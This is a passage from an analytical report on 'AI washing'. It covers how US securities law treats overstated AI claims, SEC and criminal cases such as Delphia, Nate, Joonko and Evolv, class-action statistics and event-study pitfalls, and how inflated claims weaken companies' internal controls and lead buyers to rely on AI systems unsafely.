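Congress created a separate protection for forecasts in 1995. In a private lawsuit, a company usually isn't liable for a forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added specific warnings, or if the investors can't show that the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection doesn't cover cases that the SEC or prosecutors bring, a company's first public share sale, or most start-ups.

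Private investors have to show two more things, reliance and loss. For a widely traded share, courts presume that the price reflected the false statement and that anyone who bought at that price relied on it. A start-up's shares have no such market price, so its investors must show that the claim influenced their decision. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price isn't enough to show loss. Investors must connect the false statement to a later fall in value, so someone who sold before the truth came out has no case.

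| Who brings the case | State of mind to prove | Reliance and loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors, for securities or wire fraud | Deliberate deception, beyond reasonable doubt | No |
| SEC, under the general fraud ban | Intent or recklessness | No |
| SEC, over money raised by selling securities, or over investment advisers | Negligence can be enough | No |
| Investors, under the general fraud ban | Intent or recklessness, with specific facts from the start | Both |
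| Buyers of newly issued shares, over the S-1 | None for the company itself | Usually neither, but the company can avoid damages by showing that something else caused the loss |

### Three sentences about one shopping app

Suppose a listed company's AI completes 10% of shopping orders by itself, and contractors type in the rest. The chief executive sees the figure every week.

A claim such as "Our AI is transforming how people shop" is too vague to be proved false. A court would very probably treat it as puffery, and the SEC would also have trouble penalizing it. The claim may still raise the share price slightly, as Li found for AI talk in general.

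*"We expect our AI to complete most orders without staff by next December."* This is a forecast, so investors who sued would have to overcome the 1995 law's protection for forecasts. A warning that "results may differ" might be too vague to secure that protection, but one saying that the AI currently fails on most retailers' websites would probably be specific enough. The protection doesn't apply to SEC cases, so the SEC could argue that the company had no reasonable basis for its forecast, particularly if the 10% figure hadn't moved for a year.

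The company's own records contradict its claim that "Our AI completes 95% of orders without staff," and a reasonable investor would care about the difference. The weekly report is evidence that the chief executive knew. Prosecutors could bring a case on this claim alone, but shareholders might still lose theirs if the share price didn't fall on the day the truth emerged.

Companies can mix these types in one statement. "Our AI is on track to complete most orders by December" contains a forecast and a claim about present progress, and courts can treat the two parts differently. "Our AI handles 95% of orders" might be literally true if the AI reads the delivery address and a contractor does the rest, but it would still mislead.

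### Products that did not work as described

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, involved checkable claims. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia said between 2019 and 2023 that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", a capability it did not have, and Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to show that any client had believed the claims or lost money.

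Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. *The First Real Test*, a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the SEC's allegations. Kubient's offering documents said KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that no actual data supported these claims. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. That case was about accounting fraud, so the sentence doesn't clearly show what a court would impose for exaggerating AI capabilities.

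Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had at first failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition. Presto later said its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Of the cases here, this is the closest to ordinary exaggeration, because real restaurants were using the product. It also had one of the mildest outcomes. Presto agreed not to break the law again and paid no penalty, partly because of its cooperation and poor finances.

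The case over the shopping app Nate is much more serious. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million partly by saying that the app could buy from any online shop "without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

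The allegations are unusually good evidence on the first two links of the distortion chain, belief and change. Investors asked about automation before they invested, which suggests that the answer mattered. Saniger allegedly told them that people stepped in only for "edge cases", restricted access to the dashboard that showed the real automation rate, and told staff to keep the rate secret. Quinn Emanuel adds that Nate allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that the service would look seamless. A test purchase, the obvious way to check the claim, would therefore have misled them.

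The acting US attorney said such deception "diverts capital from legitimate startups". Prosecutors don't need to prove this effect, and the announcement gives no evidence for it.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. When Quinn Emanuel reviewed the case in June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the next conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's parallel lawsuit had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. The firm describes the criminal case as the first AI-disclosure case heading towards trial rather than a settlement. Unlike the settlements, a verdict would show how a jury treats a claim about what AI can do.

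### AI companies accused of inventing customers

Several prosecutions that lawyers classify as AI washing have little to do with AI. Joonko, a recruitment start-up, claimed to use AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups. The SEC (2024) accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million by lying about Joonko's customers, revenue and number of candidates. The SEC's enforcement director at the time called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reported in September 2026 that Raz had pleaded guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison. She had sent a suspicious investor a forged bank statement and purchase orders with forged signatures.

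The charges over iLearningEngines, which sold AI-based training and automation software, are similar. In April 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a ten-count indictment of its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its former finance chief. They allege that the two fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue, according to Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026). The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton interprets the charges as conventional accounting and securities fraud at a company that marketed itself as an AI business, in *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

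AI may still have made these frauds easier, because investors who expect AI companies to grow very fast are less likely to question sudden growth. But a forged contract would have deceived investors in a logistics company too. Of the criminal cases described here, only Nate's is mainly about what the AI could do.

The SEC also punishes companies for inventing demand when it alleges only negligence, not intent. In August 2026 it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI models, and its founder, Archil Cheishvili. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), they raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, or roughly $1,300 each. They projected annual revenue of up to $250 million and claimed as many as 25 partnerships and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleged that there was no waiting list, that the partnerships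 were unenforceable, and that the projections had no reasonable basis. The case shows that companies can face SEC charges over forecasts as well as statements of fact.

### What the count of private lawsuits measures

Investors can sue without waiting for a regulator, and they increasingly sue over AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a half-yearly count by an economic consultancy and Stanford Law School, lists 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Another consultancy, NERA, counts 17 for 2025 and 18 for the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The two firms evidently use different definitions, but both counts show a sharp rise.

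These lawsuit counts don't measure AI washing. Of Cornerstone's 15 lawsuits in early 2026, seven concerned AI development and five concerned data centres. A lawsuit over a late or over-budget data centre may involve serious falsehoods but no exaggeration of what AI can do. The total is also a poor measure of how often companies exaggerate, because lawyers usually sue after a large fall in the share price. One of the Cornerstone report's co-authors told CFO Dive that when a fast-growing company hits trouble, its shares may fall a lot and class actions may follow. A company that exaggerates during a rising market may never face a lawsuit.

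AI lawsuits accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in Cornerstone's disclosure-loss index for the first half of 2026. The index adds up, across all the lawsuits, how much each company's total market value changed around the end of the period in which investors say they were misled. Cornerstone warns that the index does not measure liability or potential damages, because it includes the effect of all the news that came out at that time.

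Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and they fall from $50 to $40 on the day it admits that its AI product doesn't work. The index records a loss of $1 billion. But the company also cut its sales forecast that day for unrelated reasons, and the admission explains only $4 of the $10 fall. Investors who bought between the false claim and the admission, and still hold their shares, own 30 million. The most they could recover is about 30 million × $4 = $120 million, or 12% of the loss in the index. Investors who bought before the false claim also lost money, but they can't sue over the claim because it didn't affect the price they paid.

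A few huge companies also dominate the totals. Cornerstone's other index measures the fall from a company's highest value during the period. Two of the 15 AI lawsuits account for $1,235 billion of the $1,349 billion it attributes to AI cases. In Randall's *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026), Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, said that a few large cases can drive trends across the whole field.

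### Whose news moved the price?

Both sides in a lawsuit usually hire economists to run an event study, which estimates how much of a fall in the share price came from the truth about a false claim coming out. The economists often compare the company with both its industry and the whole market. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain why that is hard to do with AI news in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. They work for the Brattle Group, a consultancy that provides expert witnesses.

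Suppose a legal software company's shares fall 10% on the day it admits that few customers want its AI assistant. Shares in similar companies fall 6% that day, and the broad market doesn't move. The company's shares normally move one-for-one with its industry, so its abnormal return is −10% measured against the broad market and −4% measured against the industry. The right measure depends on why the similar companies' shares fell.

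If the other companies' shares fell because an AI developer had launched a competing product that morning, the effect of the company's own news is closer to −4%, and a comparison with the broad market would wrongly count industry news as the company's own. Something similar happened in February 2026, when Anthropic released a legal tool for its Claude assistant and shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. But if the others fell because investors took the admission as a sign that nobody wants AI legal assistants, the effect is closer to −10%, and the industry comparison would leave out part of the damage that the company's news caused.

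Competitors' shares can also move in the opposite direction. When Intel announced a delay to its new chip technology in July 2020, shares of its rival AMD rose. An industry index that includes AMD would also have risen, so the model would have predicted a higher return for Intel and overstated Intel's loss.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis without the affected competitors, trying other indices, and checking prices minute by minute. In the example, if competitors' shares had already fallen an hour before the company's admission, the admission can't have caused that fall. None of these checks works well if the two pieces of news arrive together. The problem also affects academic event studies of AI talk, although averaging over many companies and dates should make it less severe.

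### Which lawsuits survive

Many private lawsuits fail before investors see the company's internal records. Under the 1995 law, investors must set out specific facts about each false statement and the speaker's state of mind, and they generally can't demand documents until a judge finds those facts sufficient.

iLearningEngines is a striking example. On 27 March 2026 Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented Chidambaran, announced that a federal judge had permanently dismissed investors' claims of false revenue reporting. The judge found that they had not adequately alleged false statements, intent, a loss the statements had caused, or even their right to sue. Three weeks later prosecutors unsealed the indictment that called nearly all the revenue fabricated. The indictment may yet fail at trial, and the two cases needn't cover the same statements. But prosecutors can subpoena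 bank records and question employees under oath before they file charges, whereas investors have to start from what is already public. A dismissal therefore doesn't show that a company told the truth.

In 2025, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors who said GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, had overstated its AI features' abilities and the demand for them. The judge found much of the disputed language too vague or not adequately shown to be false.

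A lawsuit against the lending company Upstart got further. Upstart uses AI to decide whom to lend to, and its shares collapsed in 2022 as interest rates rose and its loans performed worse than expected. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio rejected investors' claims about general praise for the model but let them proceed with claims about more specific statements on its performance. This is the same difference as between "transforming" and "95%" in the shopping example. By July 2026 Upstart faced another class action over its AI statements, in California, according to Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*. The property company Opendoor agreed in 2025 to pay $39 million to settle a case in which investors said its pricing algorithm couldn't adjust to a changing housing market.

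Warnings can be hard to challenge as well. Johannesson and colleagues report that AI-related disclosures in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies rose by about 700% between fiscal 2019 and 2024, and that by 2024 most of the discussion was in the risk section. A company might warn that its AI "may not perform as expected" when it already knows that it doesn't. In May 2026 a federal appeals court considered a similar complaint against the clothing retailer Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. According to Cornerstone Research, the court refused to treat every warning as misleading just because the risk has already come true in some way, and gave weight to the fact that every clothing retailer faces this risk. If judges reason the same way about AI, generic warnings will usually be safe, though specific ones might not be.

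Almost no securities class action reaches a jury. Three did in the first half of 2026, making it the first year since 2009 with more than one, and none of the three was about AI. In one, the jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter, a claim that could be checked by counting.

### Does punishment deter?

For most of the SEC's settlements, the penalties are small compared with the money involved.

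| Company | Money raised | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Claims made mainly to clients | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Claims made mainly to clients | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | No figure in the SEC's findings above | No penalty |
| GenesisAI | Over $5.3 million | Founder pays about $109,000, including interest |
| Joonko | About $27 million | Founder pleaded guilty, faces up to 20 years |
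| Nate | Over $40 million | Founder pleaded not guilty |

Cheishvili's payment is about 2% of what GenesisAI raised. The comparison is a little unfair, because a founder doesn't keep everything a company raises, and the SEC counted $50,000 of the payment as ill-gotten gains to return. Still, a payment of that size might not deter a founder who expects an exaggerated pitch to bring in several years of salary, even if the founder were certain to owe it.

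Prison is a much stronger threat, and it falls on the person who made the claim. A company usually pays a penalty or settlement from its own funds or insurance, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, offers a comparison from outside AI. She settled with the SEC for a $500,000 penalty, less than 0.1% of the $700 million Theranos had raised, though she also gave up shares and voting control. A criminal court later sentenced her to more than 11 years. But pardons can weaken this threat. Trevor Milton, who founded the truck maker Nikola and whose promotional video showed a truck that was actually rolling downhill, received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

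Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which seems to be low for ordinary exaggeration. Randall reports that companies on the two main US exchanges faced class actions at an annual rate of 4.4% in early 2026. About 13% of those lawsuits concerned AI, which implies that a listed company has roughly a 0.6% chance of an AI lawsuit in a given year. The chance is higher for companies that talk a lot about AI, and higher still if their shares have just fallen. Alston & Bird warn companies not to judge this risk by how active regulators are, so a change in the SEC's priorities or staffing may not reduce it much.

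The cases seem most likely to deter the kinds of claim that were already the riskiest. Founders can learn from the Nate case not to tell investors that AI does work done by call-centre staff, but chief executives can also learn from the GitLab case that vague enthusiasm is fairly safe. If companies respond by replacing "our AI resolves 90% of complaints" with "AI is at the heart of our customer service", they will tell fewer lies, but investors will have less to check.

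No published study seems to have tested this by comparing AI talk before and after the Delphia and Global Predictions settlements of March 2024. Li's data end only a few months after the settlements, and Cao and colleagues' data end before them. The gap Li found between AI talk and AI hiring opened well before the SEC's first case. Even with newer data, a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because AI products improved and investors' interest grew over the same months.

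Investment advisers would make a better test. They file public descriptions of their business with the SEC, and the first two cases involved such firms. A researcher could compare their AI claims with those of similar advisers in Canada or Europe, whom the SEC mostly doesn't supervise, and count checkable claims separately from vague ones. If the cases deterred lying, unsupported checkable claims should have fallen more in the United States. If firms mainly learned to write more carefully, vague claims should have risen there instead. The researcher would also need to check whether some advisers that use AI stopped describing it.

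## What do inflated claims do to risk management inside companies?

An inflated AI claim can mislead people inside a company as well as its investors. Directors, compliance staff, auditors and insurers rarely inspect an AI system themselves, so they depend on what managers and engineers tell them. If they believe a false description, they may set up controls for a system that doesn't exist and none for the one customers use. A few enforcement cases partly fit this account, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. Researchers know much more about what companies write about AI risk than about how they manage it.

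### How a false description weakens controls

Suppose the invented shopping company, whose AI completes 10% of orders while contractors type in the rest, takes 20,000 orders a day. If its directors believe the public claim of 95%, they think contractors handle 1,000 orders a day, when the real number is 18,000. They will probably spend the risk budget on the software, testing each update and arranging a backup in case it fails. But the company's larger risk may be that hundreds of contractors can see customers' addresses and card details. Directors who think there are only a few dozen contractors are less likely to ask who has access to customers' data.

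Overstated accuracy leaves the right controls in place but makes them too weak. Suppose a lender believes its model gets 99% of decisions right, so its staff recheck only 100 of every 10,000. If the true rate is 90%, the model makes 1,000 errors instead of the expected 100, and the staff catch about ten. That check would expose the false figure, because at 99% accuracy they should have found only about one. The error goes uncorrected only if nobody compares the errors found with the number expected, or if the result never reaches the people who set the controls.

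A manager who has exaggerated to investors has a reason to keep results that contradict the claims from spreading inside the company. Nate's founder allegedly restricted access to the company's automation dashboard, which would also have hidden the real automation rate from colleagues who might have raised concerns.

Directors face only modest legal pressure to check AI claims themselves. Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks, but directors who set up a reporting system and received false reports from it will usually avoid liability. Akerman lawyers note in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the doctrine to AI governance.

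Auditors will catch some false claims. They test the systems that produce the accounts, so a company that says AI matches its invoices may have to show them the AI doing it. When a company sells AI, though, auditors mainly check whether the sales are real, and sales can be real even if the product works badly.

Insurers have a stake in whether AI claims are accurate, because the liability insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers pays legal costs and settlements when investors sue. An insurer that believes an inflated claim may charge too little. The company may lose its cover if the insurer later shows that the application contained a false statement. Both sides would benefit from checking AI claims before they sign. Insurers mostly keep their questionnaires and pricing confidential, so it is hard to tell how many check these claims.

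### What the first SEC cases found about controls

The SEC punished Delphia and Global Predictions for poor controls as well as for false claims. It charged both under its Compliance Rule, which requires investment advisers to have written procedures to prevent violations.

Delphia's failure is more surprising because the company kept making claims it had already admitted were false. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in July 2021 that it had not used clients' data to pick investments and had no algorithm that could. It corrected its official brochure the next month, created a compliance manager's job and hired two outside compliance firms. Yet until August 2023 it continued to make false claims. It emailed new clients that their data was helping to train its algorithm,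 and repeated the claim about using clients' data in a press release in November 2022.

The SEC blamed unclear responsibilities at Delphia, where several employees and consultants reviewed advertising but no procedure set out who had to approve what. Delphia also had no policy on social media. The SEC found that Global Predictions had failed to implement procedures for reviewing and approving its marketing, according to Compliance Week. The firm also couldn't produce documents to support its claim to be the first regulated adviser of its kind.

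These findings are good evidence that weak controls allow inflated claims to persist, but not that inflated claims weaken controls, which is the effect in question here. The closest evidence of that effect is Delphia's handling of personal data. Delphia collected some data from clients between 2019 and 2023 and never used it for investing, so those clients accepted a privacy risk for a service that did not exist. Both firms were online advisers to individual clients, and their failures may not be typical of a large company with its own legal department.

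### How companies describe AI risk in their annual reports

Listed companies have to describe their most important risks in a separate section of the 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously*, searched that section in more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%, and most of the increase came after 2022. When the team checked 385 keyword matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

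In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the description of their business. Some of them may fear competitors or criminals who use AI. But a warning also provides legal protection for little effort, and a lawyer who sees AI warnings in every rival's report has little reason to leave one out.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies to see how specific the warnings were. The companies were the ten largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time in 2024 and only as a risk. Legal risks, such as new regulation, came up most often, followed by competitive ones, such as falling behind. The ranking of topics is probably more reliable than the sentence counts, which don't fit the size of the sample. The researchers report an average of nine sentences per report on legal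 risk alone for the third group, but that group supplied only about five sentences per company in total.

All three groups relied heavily on vague language. The large technology companies tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to the limits of their own systems. Meta warned that there "can be no assurance" that AI would improve its products, a warning any company could give about any technology. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies made a more useful disclosure, telling investors that neither its manager nor the businesses it owned could fully validate how AI tools reach their outputs.

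Only the second kind of warning could help a director or an investor, because it identifies a missing control. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not count how many warnings were of each kind, so their finding that most were vague is a judgement from close reading. They also did not examine the companies' internal practices. A company that publishes a vague warning may still test its systems carefully, and may have left out the details on a lawyer's advice.

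### Do investors learn anything from the warnings?

Cao and colleagues also tested whether companies that warn about AI have riskier shares. They compared companies that mentioned AI in the risk section with others in the same broad industry and year, allowing for size, age, debt and similar traits. In the following year, the shares of companies with a warning were about 9% more volatile than average, excluding movements explained by the wider market. The variance that traders expected, estimated from option prices, was about 43% higher. Variance is the square of volatility, so this corresponds to roughly 19% more expected volatility.

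Cao and colleagues conclude that investors learn about risk from the warnings and react to it. The data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that companies with volatile shares are more likely to mention AI. The industry groups are very broad. The "information" group includes software start-ups, newspapers and phone companies, and 22% of its companies had an AI warning in 2023, the highest percentage of any group. The study has no firm fixed effects, so it does not show whether a company's shares became more volatile after its first warning.

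The result may also be out of date. Only 1.2% of the reports that Cao and colleagues studied, from 2010 to 2023, contained an AI warning, and a warning that rare may well be informative. Once more than two in five companies include one, investors can learn much less from its presence and need the details to identify which companies have a serious problem.

### Do companies that overstate AI understate its risks?

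No published study seems to have tested this directly. A researcher would need to identify companies that exaggerate what their AI can do and then compare their risk sections with those of companies whose claims are accurate.

Counting the warnings would not be enough, because a company that exaggerates has a legal motive to include more of them. But it can't easily include specific ones, since admitting how often its AI fails would contradict its claims. Companies that exaggerate are therefore likely to give vague warnings, though not necessarily few. For example, when Presto Automation at first did not disclose who ran its speech recognition, it also hid its dependence on a supplier.

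The indirect evidence is weak:

- **Annual reports.** In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' data for 2024, about 24% of companies mentioned AI in the description of their business, and 7% did so without mentioning it as a risk. So nearly three in ten companies that promoted AI gave no warning about it. But some of them may use AI for something too minor to need one.
- **Event reports.** Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified two-thirds of those with enough text as positive and 18% as negative, and safety rarely came up. They did not compare these with 8-Ks on other subjects, so the positive tone may be normal for the form. Good news about AI was also plentiful in those years.
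- **Control problems.** *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026) covers 53 large American companies from 2020 to 2024. As a company used more AI terms in its annual report, references to weak internal controls, corrected accounts and investigations at first rose and then fell. The paper's explanation is that oversight catches up as AI becomes routine. Companies that promote AI most heavily might also prefer not to discuss their problems, and word counts can't separate the two. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it says nothing about whether any of the AI claims were false.

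A better test could start with Li's comparison of AI talk and AI staff. If exaggeration hides risk, companies that talk about AI but employ nobody to build it should give vaguer risk warnings than companies that talk about it as much and have staff building it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have published a tool that extracts the warnings, so the main work would be grading how specific each one is.

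### Would stricter disclosure rules help?

The SEC already expects more than most companies provide. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the division that reviews company filings, published a statement on what its staff would look for. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues summarise it, companies should define what they mean by AI, describe risks specific to their own business, and be able to support their claims. A staff statement is not a rule, but staff can follow up with written questions, and a company's lawyers then have to ask its engineers for the answers. This is one of the few ways a disclosure requirement directly prompts an internal check.

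Staff have sent few of these questions. Robbins LLP (2026), a law firm that represents shareholders, cites a count by another firm, Orrick, of 92 AI-related comments to 56 companies since 2021. About 3,500 companies mentioned AI in their 2024 annual reports, so fewer than one in fifty could have received a comment.

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress created to advise the agency, recommended disclosure guidelines under which companies would define AI, disclose how the board oversees it, and report its material effects on internal operations separately from its effects on consumers. The committee cited a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law blog Free Writings & Perspectives reports that the vote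 was not unanimous.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, saying that existing rules already require companies to report anything material about AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He is right about the law, since a company that hides a serious AI failure can already face a fraud case. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) called the recommendation unlikely to lead to new rules but still a useful guide to good practice.

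The stronger objection is that new rules might only produce more boilerplate. Companies could meet the requirement on board oversight with one sentence saying that the audit committee oversees AI, even if no one on the committee has ever seen a test result. Companies would also have to pay lawyers to write the new passages, which would cost small companies proportionally more.

Cybersecurity is the best available precedent for AI disclosure rules. The SEC issued guidance on it in 2011 and 2018, then in 2023 required companies to report material incidents within four business days and describe their risk management every year. Strauss and colleagues want similar rules for AI, covering events such as a model mispricing loans or the sudden loss of a supplier's model. They write that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", but they cite only the rule itself, which can't show what companies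 did afterwards. The studies that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review found that companies wrote more about cyber risk after the earlier guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better.

The separate report on material effects seems the most likely of the committee's three proposals to improve risk management, because companies would have to measure those effects first. A retailer required to state how many customer complaints its AI resolved without staff would have to count them, and its directors would see the number too. The requirement to define AI would cost little and would mostly help people who compare companies.

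Even well-designed rules for annual reports would not reach start-ups, or claims made outside official filings, such as Delphia's emails to its clients.

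## Do overstated capabilities lead buyers and users to take unsafe decisions?

Companies often describe their AI to customers in the same words they use with investors. Some customers then use the product in place of a guard, a nurse or an older machine, and people can get hurt if it fails more often than the company claimed. Experiments and surveys give fairly good evidence that people expect more of a system, and rely on it more, when its maker describes it as more capable. The best-documented cases, which involve weapons scanners, cars and hospital software, are weaker evidence because none proves that an inflated claim caused an injury, and only the scanner company clearly made the disputed claims to both customers and investors in the same words.

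### From a claim to a missed weapon

Suppose 10,000 people attend each match at a stadium and 5 of them carry weapons. A scanner that catches 99% of weapons misses one every 20 matches on average. A scanner that catches 70% misses 1.5 per match, thirty times as many.

The claim does most of its harm by leading the stadium to drop other safeguards. Suppose guards also search bags and find half the weapons that the scanner misses. A manager who believes the 99% figure will calculate that ending the searches lets in one extra weapon every 40 matches, and may decide that the searches aren't worth the guards' wages. If the true figure is 70%, ending them lets in three extra weapons every four matches.

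The scanner can leave visitors safer or less safe than before. If it replaced metal detectors that caught 80% of weapons, the number missed rises from 1 to 1.5 per match. If the stadium had no checks, the number falls from 5 to 1.5, and an exaggerated claim may have made the place safer by persuading the manager to buy something. The harm link in the three-link definition of distortion therefore depends on what the buyer would have done with the true figure.

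False alarms can also make screening less safe. If the scanner goes off for half of all visitors, guards have to search about 5,000 people to find at most five weapons. After a few hundred searches that turn up only laptops and water bottles, some guards will probably start letting people through unsearched.

### Do claims change how closely people watch a system?

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people rely more on a model when they are told it is more accurate. Participants guessed whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see each other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Groups that were told the model was more accurate adopted its answer more often, but the stated accuracy mattered less once participants had seen how often the model was right.

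Speed dating is a low-stakes task, and the participants were not professionals. The weakening effect is still informative, because it depends on feedback that many safety systems don't provide. A school learns that its scanner missed a knife only if someone uses the knife or happens to see it.

Names also affect what people expect. In *What's in a name?*, a survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh (2020) asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems by name, without naming the carmakers. Of these drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. The others included Cadillac's Super Cruise, which did allow hands-free driving on some highways.

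Singer and Jenness (2020) tested the effect of marketing-style descriptions in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They described the same system to two groups, calling it "AutonoDrive" and emphasizing its conveniences to one, and calling it "DriveAssist" and emphasizing its limits to the other. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system and more willing to do distracting things while using it. Because the name and the description changed together, the study can't show which mattered more.

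The two driving studies measured what people expected or said they would do, so they are better evidence that overstated claims change beliefs than that they change behavior. None of the three studies followed guards, nurses or drivers through months of real work, when experience and boredom might matter more than the maker's claims.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv advertised that visitors could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. Schools made up half of its business, with scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

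In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of falsely claiming in its marketing that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a New York school, where someone used it to stab a student. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that in a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught only 58% of knives.

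The sensitivity setting is central to the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that the Express scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and raised too many false alarms at settings that detected them better. A vendor could honestly measure a scanner's detection rate at a high setting and its false alarm rate at a low one, but advertising the two figures together would mislead buyers, because no customer could get both at once.

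Buyers who can't run their own tests rely on outside ones, and the FTC alleged that Evolv had interfered with those too. Evolv promoted a report by a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. Sports Litigation Alert reports that Evolv published a 25-page version of the 52-page report and left out the concerns about detection.

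Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid no penalty. The court order of 5 December 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results unless Evolv has reliable evidence for them. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

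Evolv gave investors the same description. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024), filed for the investor Gerald Raby, quotes the June 2021 document that asked shareholders to approve the merger that took Evolv public. The document said the products "reliably detect guns, improvised explosives, and large knives" while ignoring phones and keys. Evolv repeated the sentence in its annual reports for 2021 and 2022. The 2021 report also warned that there was no guarantee the products would detect every attack. Raby's lawyers called this warning misleading because Evolv allegedly already knew of specific failures.

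The Evolv case concerns corporate disclosure as well as marketing. Investors sued, and Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports a proposed settlement worth about 9% of the estimated maximum damages. The SEC's inquiry into Evolv's marketing, which began in February 2024, was still open when the company filed its *Form 10-K* in March 2026.

The Evolv case gives reasonable support to the idea that overstated capabilities change buyers' decisions. Schools signed multi-year contracts, and the FTC alleged that false claims had induced them to buy. The case also suggests that schools wasted money. Evolv advised them to add conveyor belts and warned that they might need more staff, which undercut the promised savings. The Granite School District in Utah pays $70,000 a year for a four-year lease, plus $250,000 a year for the security staff who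 run the scanners.

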